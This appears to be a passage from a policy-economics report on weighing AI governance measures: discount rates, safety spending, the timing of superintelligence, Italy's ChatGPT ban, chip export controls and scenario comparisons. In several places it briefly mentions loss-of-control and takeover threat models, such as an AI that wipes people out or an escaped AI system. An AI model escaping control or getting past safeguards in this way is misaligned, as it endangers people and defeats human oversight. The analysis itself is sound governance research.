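Here d is pure time preference, g is the expected yearly growth in consumption per person, L is the allowance for risk, and μ is how fast extra money loses its value as people get richer. An extra pound is worth half as much to someone twice as rich if μ is 1, and about 42% as much if μ is 1.25.

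### The official rates

The UK used a discount rate of 3.5% until October 2026, based on the values in HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026). An independent review, Freeman and Groom's *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026), recommended different values in June.

| Part of the rate | Old UK value | Review's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference (d) | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Growth in wealth (μg) | 1 × 2% = 2% | 1.25 × 1.5% = 1.875% |
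| Adjustment for rare economic disasters | None | −0.5% |
| Allowance for risk (L) | 1% | 1% |
| Total | 3.5% | 2.875%, set at 3% |

Freeman and Groom rounded the total up after comparing it with the yields on inflation-linked government bonds, a survey of stakeholders, and other countries' guidance. The Chancellor confirmed the cut to 3% in the October Budget. According to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works, the Treasury accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part.

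In the United States, federal agencies following the 2003 version of Circular A-4 calculate a rule's value at discount rates of 3% and 7%. The higher rate approximates what private investors would have earned with the money before tax, so it suits rules that displace private investment.

Freeman and Groom recommended a rate of only 1.5% for projects that insure society against disaster, such as pandemic preparedness, if the Treasury agrees to each exception. Such projects benefit people when they are in trouble and extra resources are worth most. A safeguard against an AI-enabled epidemic seems to fit this description, but a rule whose benefits would arrive mainly in a booming, AI-driven economy does not, because people would be unusually rich by then.

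AI could also change the growth term. If it raised consumption growth to 10% a year, time preference and growth alone would give a discount rate of 13%. Freeman and Groom advise against using a standard rate for projects so large that they could affect the economy's growth, and recommend analyzing their effects on welfare directly. This advice would surely apply to a pause on AI development.

### The two measures at different rates

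The choice between the standing audit requirement (A) and the later emergency control (B) shows how much an ordinary discount rate matters. B had the larger total gain, but all of it came in the third five-year period.

| Yearly rate | Factor per five years | Net gain from A | Net gain from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 0.93 | 1.51 | 2.15 |
| 3% | 0.86 | 1.35 | 1.86 |
| 3.5% | 0.84 | 1.30 | 1.77 |
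| 7% | 0.71 | 1.02 | 1.27 |
| 15% | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

B scores higher than A at every official discount rate. A catches up only at a rate of 15%, far above what impatience or normal economic growth could justify. Growth of about 11.5% a year would justify it, but the points in this example mostly measure the risk of catastrophe, so the growth argument largely doesn't apply.

The chance that the measures become obsolete is a better reason for a steep discount rate. AI changes quickly, and a control written for one kind of system could be pointless within a few years. With no other discounting, a 13% yearly chance of this makes A and B equal. At 15%, A is slightly ahead, by 0.54 to 0.49. If the analyst also discounts at 3%, a yearly chance of about 10% makes them equal.

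These figures assume that the costs stop when a measure becomes pointless, but governments often leave old rules in place and companies keep paying to comply with them. If the costs continue in full, A catches up with B when the yearly chance of a measure becoming pointless is only about 8%.

The two measures may also become obsolete at different rates. A general duty to undergo audits could outlast several generations of models, while a control on one type of system might not. A single high discount rate would discount the benefits of both equally. The Treasury's old 1% risk allowance combined the risk of obsolescence with existential risk and individual mortality, and the guidance never specified the proportions. Freeman and Groom want analysts to account for obsolescence when estimating each project's benefits instead, which is the better approach here.

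### How much to spend on safety

The Stanford economist Charles Jones applies the tools of health and safety policy to the risk that AI kills everyone. According to Gilson (2026), the dangers Jones has in mind are that someone could use AI to make a supervirus, or that AI itself could turn out like a superintelligent alien that wipes people out.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones starts from the value US policymakers place on an existing life, roughly $10 million. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. If people would face the risk over two decades, that is $5,000 a year, or about 5% of GDP. He also draws a comparison with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in economic activity to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

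On the no-intervention path, AI develops and nobody pays to reduce the danger. Jones's model maximizes the welfare of people alive today, who value both consumption and survival. His main assumptions concern the size of the risk, when it would arrive and how much of it spending could remove. In most of the cases he considers, it is worth spending at least 1% of GDP a year (around $300 billion for the United States), even if future generations are given no weight.

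The level of spending that can be justified depends a good deal on the assumptions. According to Klement's investor newsletter *Preventing the Terminator scenario*, one case justifies spending about four times the US defense budget. Halving the risk in that case lowers the figure to 8.3% of GDP. If spending removes only a fifth of the risk instead of half, it falls to 5.9%. Valuing the lives of future children and grandchildren raises it to 29.5%.

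Effectiveness is the least certain input, because no country has ever spent 1% of its GDP on AI safety. At about $90,000 of GDP per head, spending 1% for ten years costs each person $9,000. At $10 million per life, the spending breaks even if it lowers the risk of everyone dying by 0.09 percentage points. If that risk is 1%, the program would have to remove less than a tenth of it.

The discount rate has little effect on this calculation because the danger falls within a decade or two and the value of a life already reflects how people feel about their remaining years. The spending does not slow AI down, so people give up only consumption. A law that delays AI also makes people wait for the benefits of AI.

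### How fast to adopt a risky technology

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a technology, such as generative AI, that raises productivity in many sectors but may turn out to be harmful. People learn about the danger over time. If disaster strikes, a sector that has come to depend on the technology may be unable to go back to the old one.

On the no-intervention path, each firm adopts the technology when that is profitable and ignores any damage that would fall on other people. The objective is the discounted value of output minus damage. A sector that waits a year gives up only that year's gain, since it can still adopt later, but adopting now carries some risk of a disaster it can't undo. It should therefore adopt once the yearly gain exceeds the yearly chance of such a disaster multiplied by the loss that would follow.

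Acemoglu and Lensman derive a threshold from this condition in their online appendix. It is the largest yearly damage after a disaster that a sector should be willing to risk. If the new technology's yearly output is 1, the threshold D is:

D = 1 + (r − n) × [(1 − k)/h − k/(r − m)]

Here k is the old technology's output as a share of the new one's, h is the yearly chance of an irreversible disaster, and n and m are the yearly productivity growth rates of the new and old technologies.

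This example uses invented values to illustrate the threshold. The new technology is twice as productive as the old, so k is 0.5. Its productivity grows by 3% a year, the old technology's grows by 2%, and the discount rate is 5%. People see a 50% chance that the new technology is dangerous. If it is, it has a 10% chance of causing a disaster each year, and a sector then has a 20% chance of being stuck with the technology. These probabilities make h 1%.

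| Change | Largest acceptable yearly damage |
|---|---|
| None | 1.67 times the technology's output |
| New technology grows by 4% a year | 1.33 times |
| Chance that it is dangerous falls to 25% | 2.67 times |
| Discount rate rises to 7% | 2.60 times |

Faster growth lowers the threshold, so fewer sectors should adopt at the start. The damage grows with the technology's productivity, so a disaster causes a larger loss, while waiting still forgoes only the current year's gain. This result holds when the damage is large and proportional to productivity. Acemoglu and Lensman call it paradoxical, and many people would expect a more promising technology to deserve faster adoption.

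Learning raises the threshold. In the example, ten years without a disaster would lower the chance that the technology is dangerous from 50% to about 26%. Adoption should therefore start slowly and speed up, broadly the path Acemoglu and Lensman find best. A higher discount rate also favors faster adoption here because it gives later losses less weight.

If firms bore only half of the damage but otherwise reasoned as a careful planner would, they would adopt wherever the total damage is below 3.33 times output, instead of the planner's 1.67. Without a rule, sectors between the two thresholds would adopt too early, and a rule's improvement score would come from slowing them down. A uniform tax would also slow the harmless sectors. Acemoglu and Lensman find that uniform regulation helps but is generally not enough. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* summarizes their preferred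 policy as a tax on the technology combined with restrictions on particular sectors.

The model suits misuse and economic disruption better than extinction, because it represents damage as a continuing loss proportional to output. It also assumes regulators can tell which sectors are dangerous, which seems doubtful for general-purpose AI models that companies use in many sectors.

### When to launch superintelligence

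The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a more extreme case in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", the condition being ordinary aging and disease. His objective counts only the number and quality of years that people now alive can expect to live.

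His simplest model compares launching superintelligence with never launching it. Without it, everyone lives out a normal life. A successful launch brings much longer lives, and a failed one kills everybody. Launching then raises average life expectancy as long as the chance of catastrophe is below about 97%. This threshold assumes that someone with 40 years left would expect to live more than 1,300 years after a successful launch.

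This threshold depends heavily on the discount rate. The calculation below uses the same lifespans and assumes that life is equally good on both paths.

| Yearly discount rate on years of life | Highest chance of catastrophe at which launching is better |
|---|---|
| 0% | 97% |
| 0.5% | 82% |
| 1.5% | 55% |
| 3% | 31% |

At a 3% discount rate, the first 40 years are worth more than twice as much as all later years. An analyst could reasonably use 1.5%, which the Treasury applied to health because the argument from economic growth doesn't apply to years of life. Even the lowest threshold in the table is far above most estimates of the risk, so discounting alone doesn't make a permanent ban attractive to someone who accepts Bostrom's objective and his hopes for medicine.

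Bostrom does not regard a 97% risk as acceptable. The simple model leaves out how gains and losses fall on different people, and the possibility that a person's thousandth year is worth less than their fiftieth. His fuller models include these effects, along with better lives after a success and safety research that lowers the risk over time. He still finds that high risks are often worth taking. Giving priority to the worst-off makes the best launch date earlier, presumably because those people tend to have the least time left.

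For many settings of his model, the best plan is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Pausing late presumably helps because researchers can test the actual system, which makes each month of delay more productive than a month spent waiting for the system to exist.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* has angered people who want AI development to slow down. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, finds its support for acceleration abhorrent, though at 58 he could expect to gain from a cure for aging. Commenters on the LessWrong version worried that readers would treat a narrow calculation as a policy recommendation. The reply was that the paper examines one moral view, which may belong in a wider one, and doesn't endorse it as the whole truth. Bostrom had planned to add an analysis that aimed to minimize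 the risk of extinction regardless of who is alive today, but left it out for length.

According to another forum post, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, it could easily be rational for humanity as a whole to accept a risk of a few percent, and selfish developers who value their own survival should accept more. Better safety techniques may therefore fail to reduce the overall risk, since a developer willing to launch at 10% risk could use them to launch sooner.

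### What a year of delay costs

When a legislature considers a pause, the no-intervention baseline includes the danger of AI as well as the medicines and extra income it would bring. An analyst who counts only the disasters that a pause prevents will always favor a longer pause if it lowers the risk at all. The surveys of AI risk have this limitation because the experts estimated only harms.

Suppose that a safe launch has the same value whenever it happens, and that the chance of catastrophe today is 10%. Launching now is worth 90% of the full value. Waiting a year is better only if the fall in risk outweighs a year's discounting. The pause then has to lower the chance of catastrophe by at least this much:

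| Yearly discount rate | Smallest reduction that justifies a one-year pause |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.45 points |
| 1.5% | 1.35 points |
| 3% | 2.7 points |
| 7% | 6.3 points |

Someone who doesn't discount but, like Bostrom, cares only about existing people would still demand about 0.7 points, because roughly 0.75% of the world's population dies each year and would miss the launch. The table slightly overstates how much people lose by waiting, because it ignores the value of their ordinary lives in the meantime.

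A high discount rate weakens the case for a pause in two ways. It lowers the value of preventing a disaster decades away, and it increases the loss from postponing AI's benefits. Only the first effect applies to an audit requirement that doesn't delay anything.

Whether the pause is worthwhile depends on how much it reduces risk, which depends on what developers do during it. If they spend the year on safety research, a reduction of 2 or 3 points out of 10 may be plausible. If they only wait, or if less careful competitors keep working, the pause could achieve nothing and still cost nearly as much.

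### Less weight for future people

At a time preference of 0.5%, the welfare of someone living a century from now counts for 61% as much as that of an equally rich person today, and the welfare of someone living 500 years from now counts for 8% as much. Discounting at this rate hardly affects the value of a rule whose benefits arrive within 15 years, but it can determine whether a measure against extinction is worthwhile. If welfare stayed at today's level forever, the whole future would be worth 200 years of present welfare at a rate of 0.5%, and its value would be unlimited at a rate of zero.

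People who favor a zero rate argue that a person's date of birth has no moral importance. They see no reason to treat distance in time differently from distance in space, and few people would accept that a death matters less because it happens in a distant country. Future people also can't vote on the risks that today's governments take on their behalf. In 2006 the Stern Review of the economics of climate change concluded that pure time preference was not ethically defensible where people today take large amounts of wealth from future generations and the loss is irreversible. HM Treasury explains that this led the UK to test long-term projects with and without pure time preference.

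One objection to a zero rate of pure time preference is that people now alive would have to sacrifice too much. If all generations count equally and there may be thousands of them, a tiny permanent improvement would justify almost any sacrifice today. Growth in wealth weakens this objection, since taking from poorer people today to help richer people later does little good overall. But growth doesn't weaken it when today's choices affect whether future people will exist at all.

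Others point out that governments act for the people who elect them. Voters may well care about their grandchildren but not much about people in the year 3000, and a government that ignored this would be imposing a moral view its citizens don't hold. Still, a common preference isn't necessarily fair, and it is difficult to measure. Freeman and Groom found few good estimates of how much time preference people want in public policy. They kept a rate of 0.5% based on the available evidence and expert opinion, but acknowledged that zero is also plausible.

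They also recommended that departments stop calculating with both rates, because they think the Treasury should have one best view of social welfare. For projects that span generations, departments would instead publish the undiscounted benefits and costs for each period, so that ministers can debate fairness separately. For measures against extinction, publishing results at both rates would be more informative, since the choice between 0% and 0.5% may matter more than anything else in the calculation.

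Even a person who gives future people equal weight should count a distant gain for less if civilization might not survive to enjoy it. For most policies, it is good enough to use the same allowance for that risk with and without the policy, but an AI governance measure may change the risk itself. If the yearly chance of extinction is 2% without the measure and 1% with it, the chance of surviving 20 years is 67% without the measure and 82% with it. An analyst who discounted both paths by the same 2% would leave out the measure's main benefit.

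## Effects observed after a measure took force

Once a measure is in force, researchers can compare what happened with an estimate of what would have happened without it, instead of simulating its effects. They have done at least part of this for a ban on ChatGPT, US controls on chip exports, and companies' safety promises.

### How researchers estimate the missing path

Suppose a country bans an AI coding tool, and its average developer goes from 120 code changes a month to 115. In a neighboring country without a ban, the average goes from 100 to 105. Looking only at the first country suggests that the ban reduced output by 5 changes a month. Comparing the two countries during the ban suggests that it increased output, since developers under the ban made 10 more changes a month than those in the neighboring country.

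Difference-in-differences combines the two comparisons. It assumes that without the ban the first country's figure would have risen by 5, as its neighbor's did, to 125. The estimated effect is 115 minus 125, a loss of 10.

Researchers can check whether the two countries' figures moved together before the ban, but not whether they would have continued to do so without it. The method also gives a wrong estimate if the measure affects the comparison group. For example, if the ban pushed the tool's maker to improve it everywhere, the neighbor's figures would include some of the ban's effect.

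When no single country is similar enough to serve as a baseline, researchers can use a weighted average of several. When no countries are comparable, they can use a projection made before the measure began. For example, if analysts predict that 8 of 12 AI companies will publish their test results by next summer without a law, and 11 do so under one, the law's estimated effect is three additional companies. Writing the projection down in advance keeps the analysts from fitting it to the result, but any error in the projection also makes the estimate wrong. If the correct prediction was 10, the law's actual effect was only one additional company.

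### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023 because it saw no legal basis for OpenAI's mass collection of personal data. It lifted the ban four weeks later, after OpenAI responded to its concerns. The ban was sudden and covered only one country, which made it unusually easy to study.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, studied Italy's ban on ChatGPT. They compared over 36,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub in Italy, Austria, France and Spain, using the four working days before the ban and the four after it. About 23% of users did some productive work on a typical day. The ban raised that share by an estimated 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. Among less experienced users, the share rose by about 2 points, mostly in the first two days, perhaps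 because ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing them down.

As a check, they applied the same method to two hypothetical bans, one set a week before the real one and the other in the week before Easter 2022. They found almost no effects, as expected.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, studied the same ban and got a different result. They followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for sixteen weeks. During the ban, developers' output fell by 6.4% and the number of new programming languages they took up fell by 8.4%. When the ban ended, activities such as reviewing other people's code rose by 9.6%. Bonabi and colleagues argue that software work runs in cycles that a four-day window misses. That is plausible, though a longer window also leaves more time for something unrelated to happen in one country and not the others. The other study also used a different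 measure, recording whether a user did anything on a given day, while *Beyond Code* measured how much a user did in a week.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the first version of Kreitmeir and Raschky's paper, reported that output fell by about 50% in the first two working days after the ban. Estimates of this one ban's effect therefore include a fall of about 50%, a fall of 6.4% and roughly no change.

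*The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) made a tighter comparison, between financial analysts in Italy and foreign analysts covering the same company, so news about the company affected both groups. The analysts in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts during the ban.

These studies estimate the harm the ban caused but not how much privacy Italians gained. A comparison with France might have missed that gain. If OpenAI changed its practices for all European users because of the ban, privacy would have improved equally in both countries and the estimated benefit would be zero.

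The studies also contain no evidence about catastrophic risk. The ban removed one 2023 chatbot from one country for a month. Developers there could still use GitHub Copilot, and searches for software that evades such blocks jumped. At most, the results help estimate the losses counted in an improvement score for a measure that cuts off access. A pause on developing new models would cause different losses, because existing models would stay in use.

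### Chip export controls since 2022

The US controls on AI chips have lasted much longer than Italy's ban, and supporters justify them partly on safety grounds. They have also changed repeatedly:

- In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Nvidia, the leading supplier, designed slightly weaker chips that complied.
- In October 2023 the US restricted those chips too, and Nvidia developed a much weaker one, the H20.
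- In January 2025 the US issued a broader framework that, for the first time, covered the weights of the most advanced closed models, the numbers that make up a trained model. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the government rescinded it in May, before its main obligations took effect.
- In April 2025 the US required licenses for the H20. It lifted that restriction in July, but China then restricted H20 imports itself.
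- In January 2026 the US began to consider sales of the stronger H200 case by case, where it had previously presumed denial. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes the conditions, which include a cap on shipments to China at half of equivalent US shipments.
- In November 2026, Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, the US issued rules against Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centers. Companies in Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries now need licenses for advanced chips.

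Difference-in-differences is of little use for studying export controls on China because there is no comparable country without the controls. Analysts instead estimate how much computing power China has and how much it would have had without them.

### China's computing power with and without the controls

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates China's total compute at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. An H100-equivalent is the arithmetic performance of one Nvidia H100, a chip that began shipping in 2022. A colleague's separate estimate, based on what China's models need for training and use, came to nearly the same total. The table's last column is a judgment about the direction in which each source would have differed.

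| Source of computing power | Estimated H100-equivalents | Probable amount without controls |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | Much larger |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | Close to zero |
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | Smaller |
| Chips rented in other countries | 1,026,000 | Smaller |

The controls' effect is the net change across all four rows. Counting only the legal sales the controls prevented would overstate it, because Chinese companies replaced some of those chips with chips from the other three sources.

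AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* makes one direct comparison with a world without controls, tentatively estimating that computing power costs Chinese companies about 60% more than it otherwise would. The chips inside China amount to about 1.8 million H100-equivalents. By a rough calculation, the same spending would have bought about 2.9 million at uncontrolled prices.

The estimated effect of the controls depends on whether Chinese companies would have rented chips abroad without them. If they would have rented a million anyway, they would have had 3.9 million chips in total, and the controls removed about 28% of that. If they rented only because they couldn't buy, they would have had 2.9 million, and the controls removed almost nothing. The true figure is probably in between, or higher if cheaper chips would have led companies to spend more. The November 2026 rule targets these rentals,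 and its improvement score could be large if Chinese companies have no other way to replace the rented chips.

Smuggling is almost as hard to measure. The research group Epoch AI, in *Diversion and resale* (2026), added up court cases and press investigations and found allegations covering nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. It then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases, assuming investigators catch 10% to 80% of smuggling. It combined the result with a second estimate, based on the number of resellers in China, to get a median of 660,000 and a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Trade statistics provide a partial check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

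The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, projected that with no chip exports to China and no smuggling, the US would gain 21 to 49 times as much new AI computing power as China in 2026, depending on how one rates the chips. Unrestricted H200 sales would cut that lead to between 1.2 and 6.7 times.

The real difference between a strict and a loose policy is likely to be smaller, because this comparison assumes perfect enforcement under one and unlimited sales under the other. Smuggling has continued under strict rules, and permitted sales do not always happen. The institute later estimated, in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer for the United States?* (2026), that the January rule could allow exports of up to a million chips. But after the US lifted its H20 restriction in 2025, China's own import limits kept sales from resuming. Removing a control may not restore the conditions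 that would have existed without it.

### What the gap between models can't show

Commentators often judge the controls by how far Chinese models trail American ones. The researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?" (December 2026) that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best downloadable model, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October, Epoch AI had estimated that downloadable models trailed closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity skills.

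A small gap does not show whether the controls worked, because that depends on how large the gap would have been without them. Suppose the gap was twelve months when the controls began and is three months now. If Chinese companies would have drawn level by now without the controls, the controls are responsible for the entire remaining gap. If Chinese companies would have been three months behind anyway, the controls had no effect on the gap.

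Several factors besides legal chip supply affect the gap. One is distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs, which lets a company catch up with less computing power. Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese companies, treats distillation as a problem separate from chips in its scenarios for 2028. Reuters reported in November 2026 that one US official considered it the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If distillation is the main reason, the gap reflects access to American models more than access to American chips.

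Chinese chips have also contributed. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, trained its V4 model partly on Huawei chips, though it's unclear for which stages. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* cites a leaked transcript in which DeepSeek's founder reportedly said its 16,000 Huawei chips were worth only about 4,000 recent Nvidia chips.

Singh reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, found that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies had developed their latest models on Nvidia Blackwell chips, which US rules bar from export to China. If he is right, the gap reflects controls that were partly evaded, and better enforcement might widen it. That would be a reason to score an enforcement measure separately from the controls.

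Even a perfect estimate of how many months the controls added to or took from the American lead would not measure their effect on safety. Some people expect a larger lead to leave more time for caution, and others expect the controls to intensify the race. An analyst would also need to forecast how the lead changes the risk.

### Did the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Critics argue that the controls are creating the competitor they were meant to hold back. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, notes in *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* that Chinese chip production sped up as the controls tightened, and thinks scarcity probably drove many of the efficiency techniques that Chinese companies have since published. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that Huawei expects to earn $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in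 2025, and that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has collapsed. Nvidia's share was about 90% before the controls, according to Epoch AI.

Supporters of the controls reply that the growth starts from a very low level. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. If Huawei used only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's chip production by 2027 would not bring it to half of Nvidia's output.

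These two claims can both be true, since one concerns growth and the other size. The answer depends on how many Nvidia chips China would have bought without the controls. Under the assumption most generous to the critics, Huawei would have made no AI chips without the controls, and Chinese customers would have needed only about 4% of Nvidia's 2026 output to match everything Huawei makes. They would almost certainly have bought more, because even under the controls, about 10% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in China since 2022, according to Epoch AI's import data.

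The critics' argument that export controls help Huawei applies only to the controls on finished chips, which give it customers. The controls on chipmaking equipment limit what Huawei can make for those customers. Epoch AI expects that, until at least the end of the decade, the equipment controls will keep Huawei's manufacturing partner from packing transistors more densely than a 5-nanometer-class process allows. An analyst should therefore score the two kinds of control separately as well as together.

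The critics have a stronger case for the 2030s. If Huawei uses its guaranteed market to pay for research, it could eventually export chips to countries that would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. Data from 2026 cannot rule that out. However, China restricted H20 imports when Nvidia could sell them, which suggests that its government would have supported domestic chipmakers to some extent anyway, so the baseline should include that support.

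### Companies' promises to the White House

In 2023 fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting model weights from theft. Apple joined in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched each company's public documents for evidence up to the end of 2024.

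The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%, although Apple had had only five months to comply. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero. Some of those eleven hardly develop models. Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever they found no public evidence, so others may have security measures that they keep secret.

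These scores measure visible compliance, not whether the promises changed what companies did, and the study was not designed to separate the two. Part of its search covered what each company had done since the start of 2023, so a practice that began in February could count toward a promise made in July.

The companies signed in three rounds, but a comparison of early signers with companies that had not yet signed would be hard to interpret. The early signers scored higher, but they were also the most prominent developers and probably under the most pressure to show progress. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments require companies to report what they did, partly to clarify whether they changed their behavior "relative to what they may have done" otherwise. A record of each company's practices on the day before it signed would be at least as useful.

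### California's SB 53 after its first months

Anthropic released a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53's publication requirement, which took effect in January 2026. This shows compliance, but it is weak evidence that the law changed the company's behavior, because Anthropic has had a safety framework since 2023 and endorsed the law before it took effect. All twelve company frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored also predate January 2026, so counting the frameworks now published would greatly overstate the law's effect.

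The same problem affects the reports that developers must publish with new models. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), developers would comply if they already give the required information in the system or model cards they release with a model. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the strictest state bills on frontier AI have failed and that the ones that became law mirror what the industry already does. California's SB 53 briefly included a duty to hire outside evaluators, but legislators removed it. Illinois kept such a duty in its law, SB 315, so if companies comply, that law should add more to what they would do anyway.

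Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) criticizes SB 53 for providing only "disclosure of intent" rather than verified compliance. Such a law could change what every company publishes without affecting how they operate.

No published study appears to have estimated SB 53's effect yet. Researchers could compare how large developers' frameworks changed after the law with how those of smaller developers changed, since smaller developers are exempt from many of its duties. This comparison would be imperfect because the largest developers also face EU rules. If SB 53 worked only by stopping developers from weakening their frameworks, the frameworks would look the same in 2027 as in 2025. Researchers could then detect the effect only by comparing them with the frameworks of developers that did weaken theirs, or with a projection,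 made in advance, of what would have happened without the law.

### Disasters that have never happened

All these methods compare an observed outcome with an estimate of what would have happened without the measure. No AI catastrophe has occurred, and probably none would have occurred without it either.

Even ten years without an epidemic would be weak evidence that safeguards work. In the biorisk scenario where effective safeguards lower the yearly risk from 1.25% to 0.4%, the chance of ten years without an epidemic is 96% if a government's safeguards work and 88% if they don't. Someone who began with even odds that the safeguards work should be only 52% confident after those ten years, and would need more than 340 years without an epidemic to reach 95% confidence.

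Comparing countries doesn't solve the problem, because an epidemic or an escaped AI system would not stop at the border of a country that had regulated AI.

Researchers can use observations to test individual steps in a risk model, such as how much computing power a control removed, or how often outsiders get past an AI model's safeguards before and after a testing rule. The later steps still depend on forecasts.

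Reported incidents provide more data than disasters because they are more frequent, but a reporting law changes how many incidents get reported. If California receives more incident reports in 2027 than in 2026, AI may have become more dangerous, or companies may have reported a larger share of incidents. To tell which, researchers would need an indicator that doesn't depend on companies' reports, such as the number of incidents that outside security researchers discover.

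A measure's costs are much easier to observe than the harms it prevents. Within weeks, economists had estimated what Italy's ban on ChatGPT cost developers, but nobody can observe a catastrophe that a measure prevented. An evaluation that counted only observed effects would therefore include all of a safety measure's visible costs and leave out its main purpose. To avoid this, the evaluator has to present a forecast of the risk removed alongside the measured costs, and label which figures are forecast and which are measured.

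## Comparing strategies when the baseline is uncertain

Some researchers doubt that anyone can forecast AI's path without intervention well enough to use it as a baseline, so they propose testing each option in several possible futures. Their doubts matter most in choices between whole strategies, such as racing to build superintelligence or halting AI development, because the baseline is then a forecast of the technology's entire future.

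### Why one forecast may not be enough

The AI strategy research group Convergence Analysis argues that neither AI experts nor skilled forecasters predict AI reliably. In a large survey, experts disagreed widely, and their answers changed with the wording of the questions. Forecasters normally start with how often similar events have happened, but no society has gone through the arrival of transformative AI. One analysis found that forecasts of AI progress in a 2019 Metaculus tournament only narrowly beat chance. In another tournament, experts and superforecasters still disagreed about AI after debating the risk of human extinction for months.

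Planning for the most likely disaster can fail even when the forecast is roughly right. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, point out that an influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020. The pandemic that came was Covid-19, and the government had not prepared for a disease that people without symptoms could spread.

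Scenario planners choose a few uncertain features of the future and combine their possible values. For example, three dates for human-level AI and three levels of difficulty in making it safe give nine scenarios. Planners have to consider the features together, because the best value of one may depend on the value of another. Human-level AI in 20 years may be better than in five if safety is hard to achieve, but worse if safety is easy, because people would miss 15 years of benefits.

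Combining scenario features quickly produces too many scenarios to manage. Convergence Analysis describes a study by Kilian and colleagues in which 14 features produced about 15 million scenarios. The researchers reduced these to four by surveying experts about each feature. The quality of the four scenarios therefore depends on the accuracy of the experts' forecasts, even though scenario planning was supposed to reduce reliance on forecasts.

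### Four responses to advanced AI

Barnett and Scher (2025) compare four broad paths in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They work on the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and believe that the current course of AI development is likely to end in catastrophe.

- In the light-touch scenario, private companies develop AI with little government intervention, much as they did when Barnett and Scher wrote in May 2025.
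- In the US national project, the US government races to build superintelligence and gain control over AI development worldwide.
- Under the threat of sabotage, rival powers keep AI development slow by threatening to disrupt each other's projects.
- In the off switch and halt, countries build the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development, and eventually use them for a global moratorium that could last decades.

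The paper rates each scenario on four risks. Light-touch is the closest scenario to a no-intervention baseline, so the table shows how many levels better or worse than light-touch each other scenario is rated.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in, such as a lasting dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light-touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Off switch and halt | Low (2 better) | Low (2 better) | Low (1 better) | Medium (same) |
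| US national project | High (same) | Low (2 better) | High (1 worse) | High (1 worse) |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium (1 better) | Low (2 better) | High (1 worse) | Medium (same) |

In total, the halt is five levels better than light-touch, the threat of sabotage is two levels better, and the national project is no better. But these levels, like the European Commission's plus signs, have no fixed size. For someone who expects loss of control to cause extinction, one level in the loss-of-control column could outweigh everything else in the table.

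The ratings mostly follow from the descriptions of the scenarios, so the halt's low risk ratings assume that it works. Barnett and Scher list "difficult to implement" among its drawbacks, but this doesn't affect the ratings. If an attempt to negotiate a halt succeeded one time in five and otherwise left the world on the light-touch path, the attempt would be worth, on average, a fifth of the halt's five-level advantage over light-touch, or less if failed attempts did damage. The ratings also leave out the benefits of AI, although Barnett and Scher count fast economic gains in favor of light-touch.

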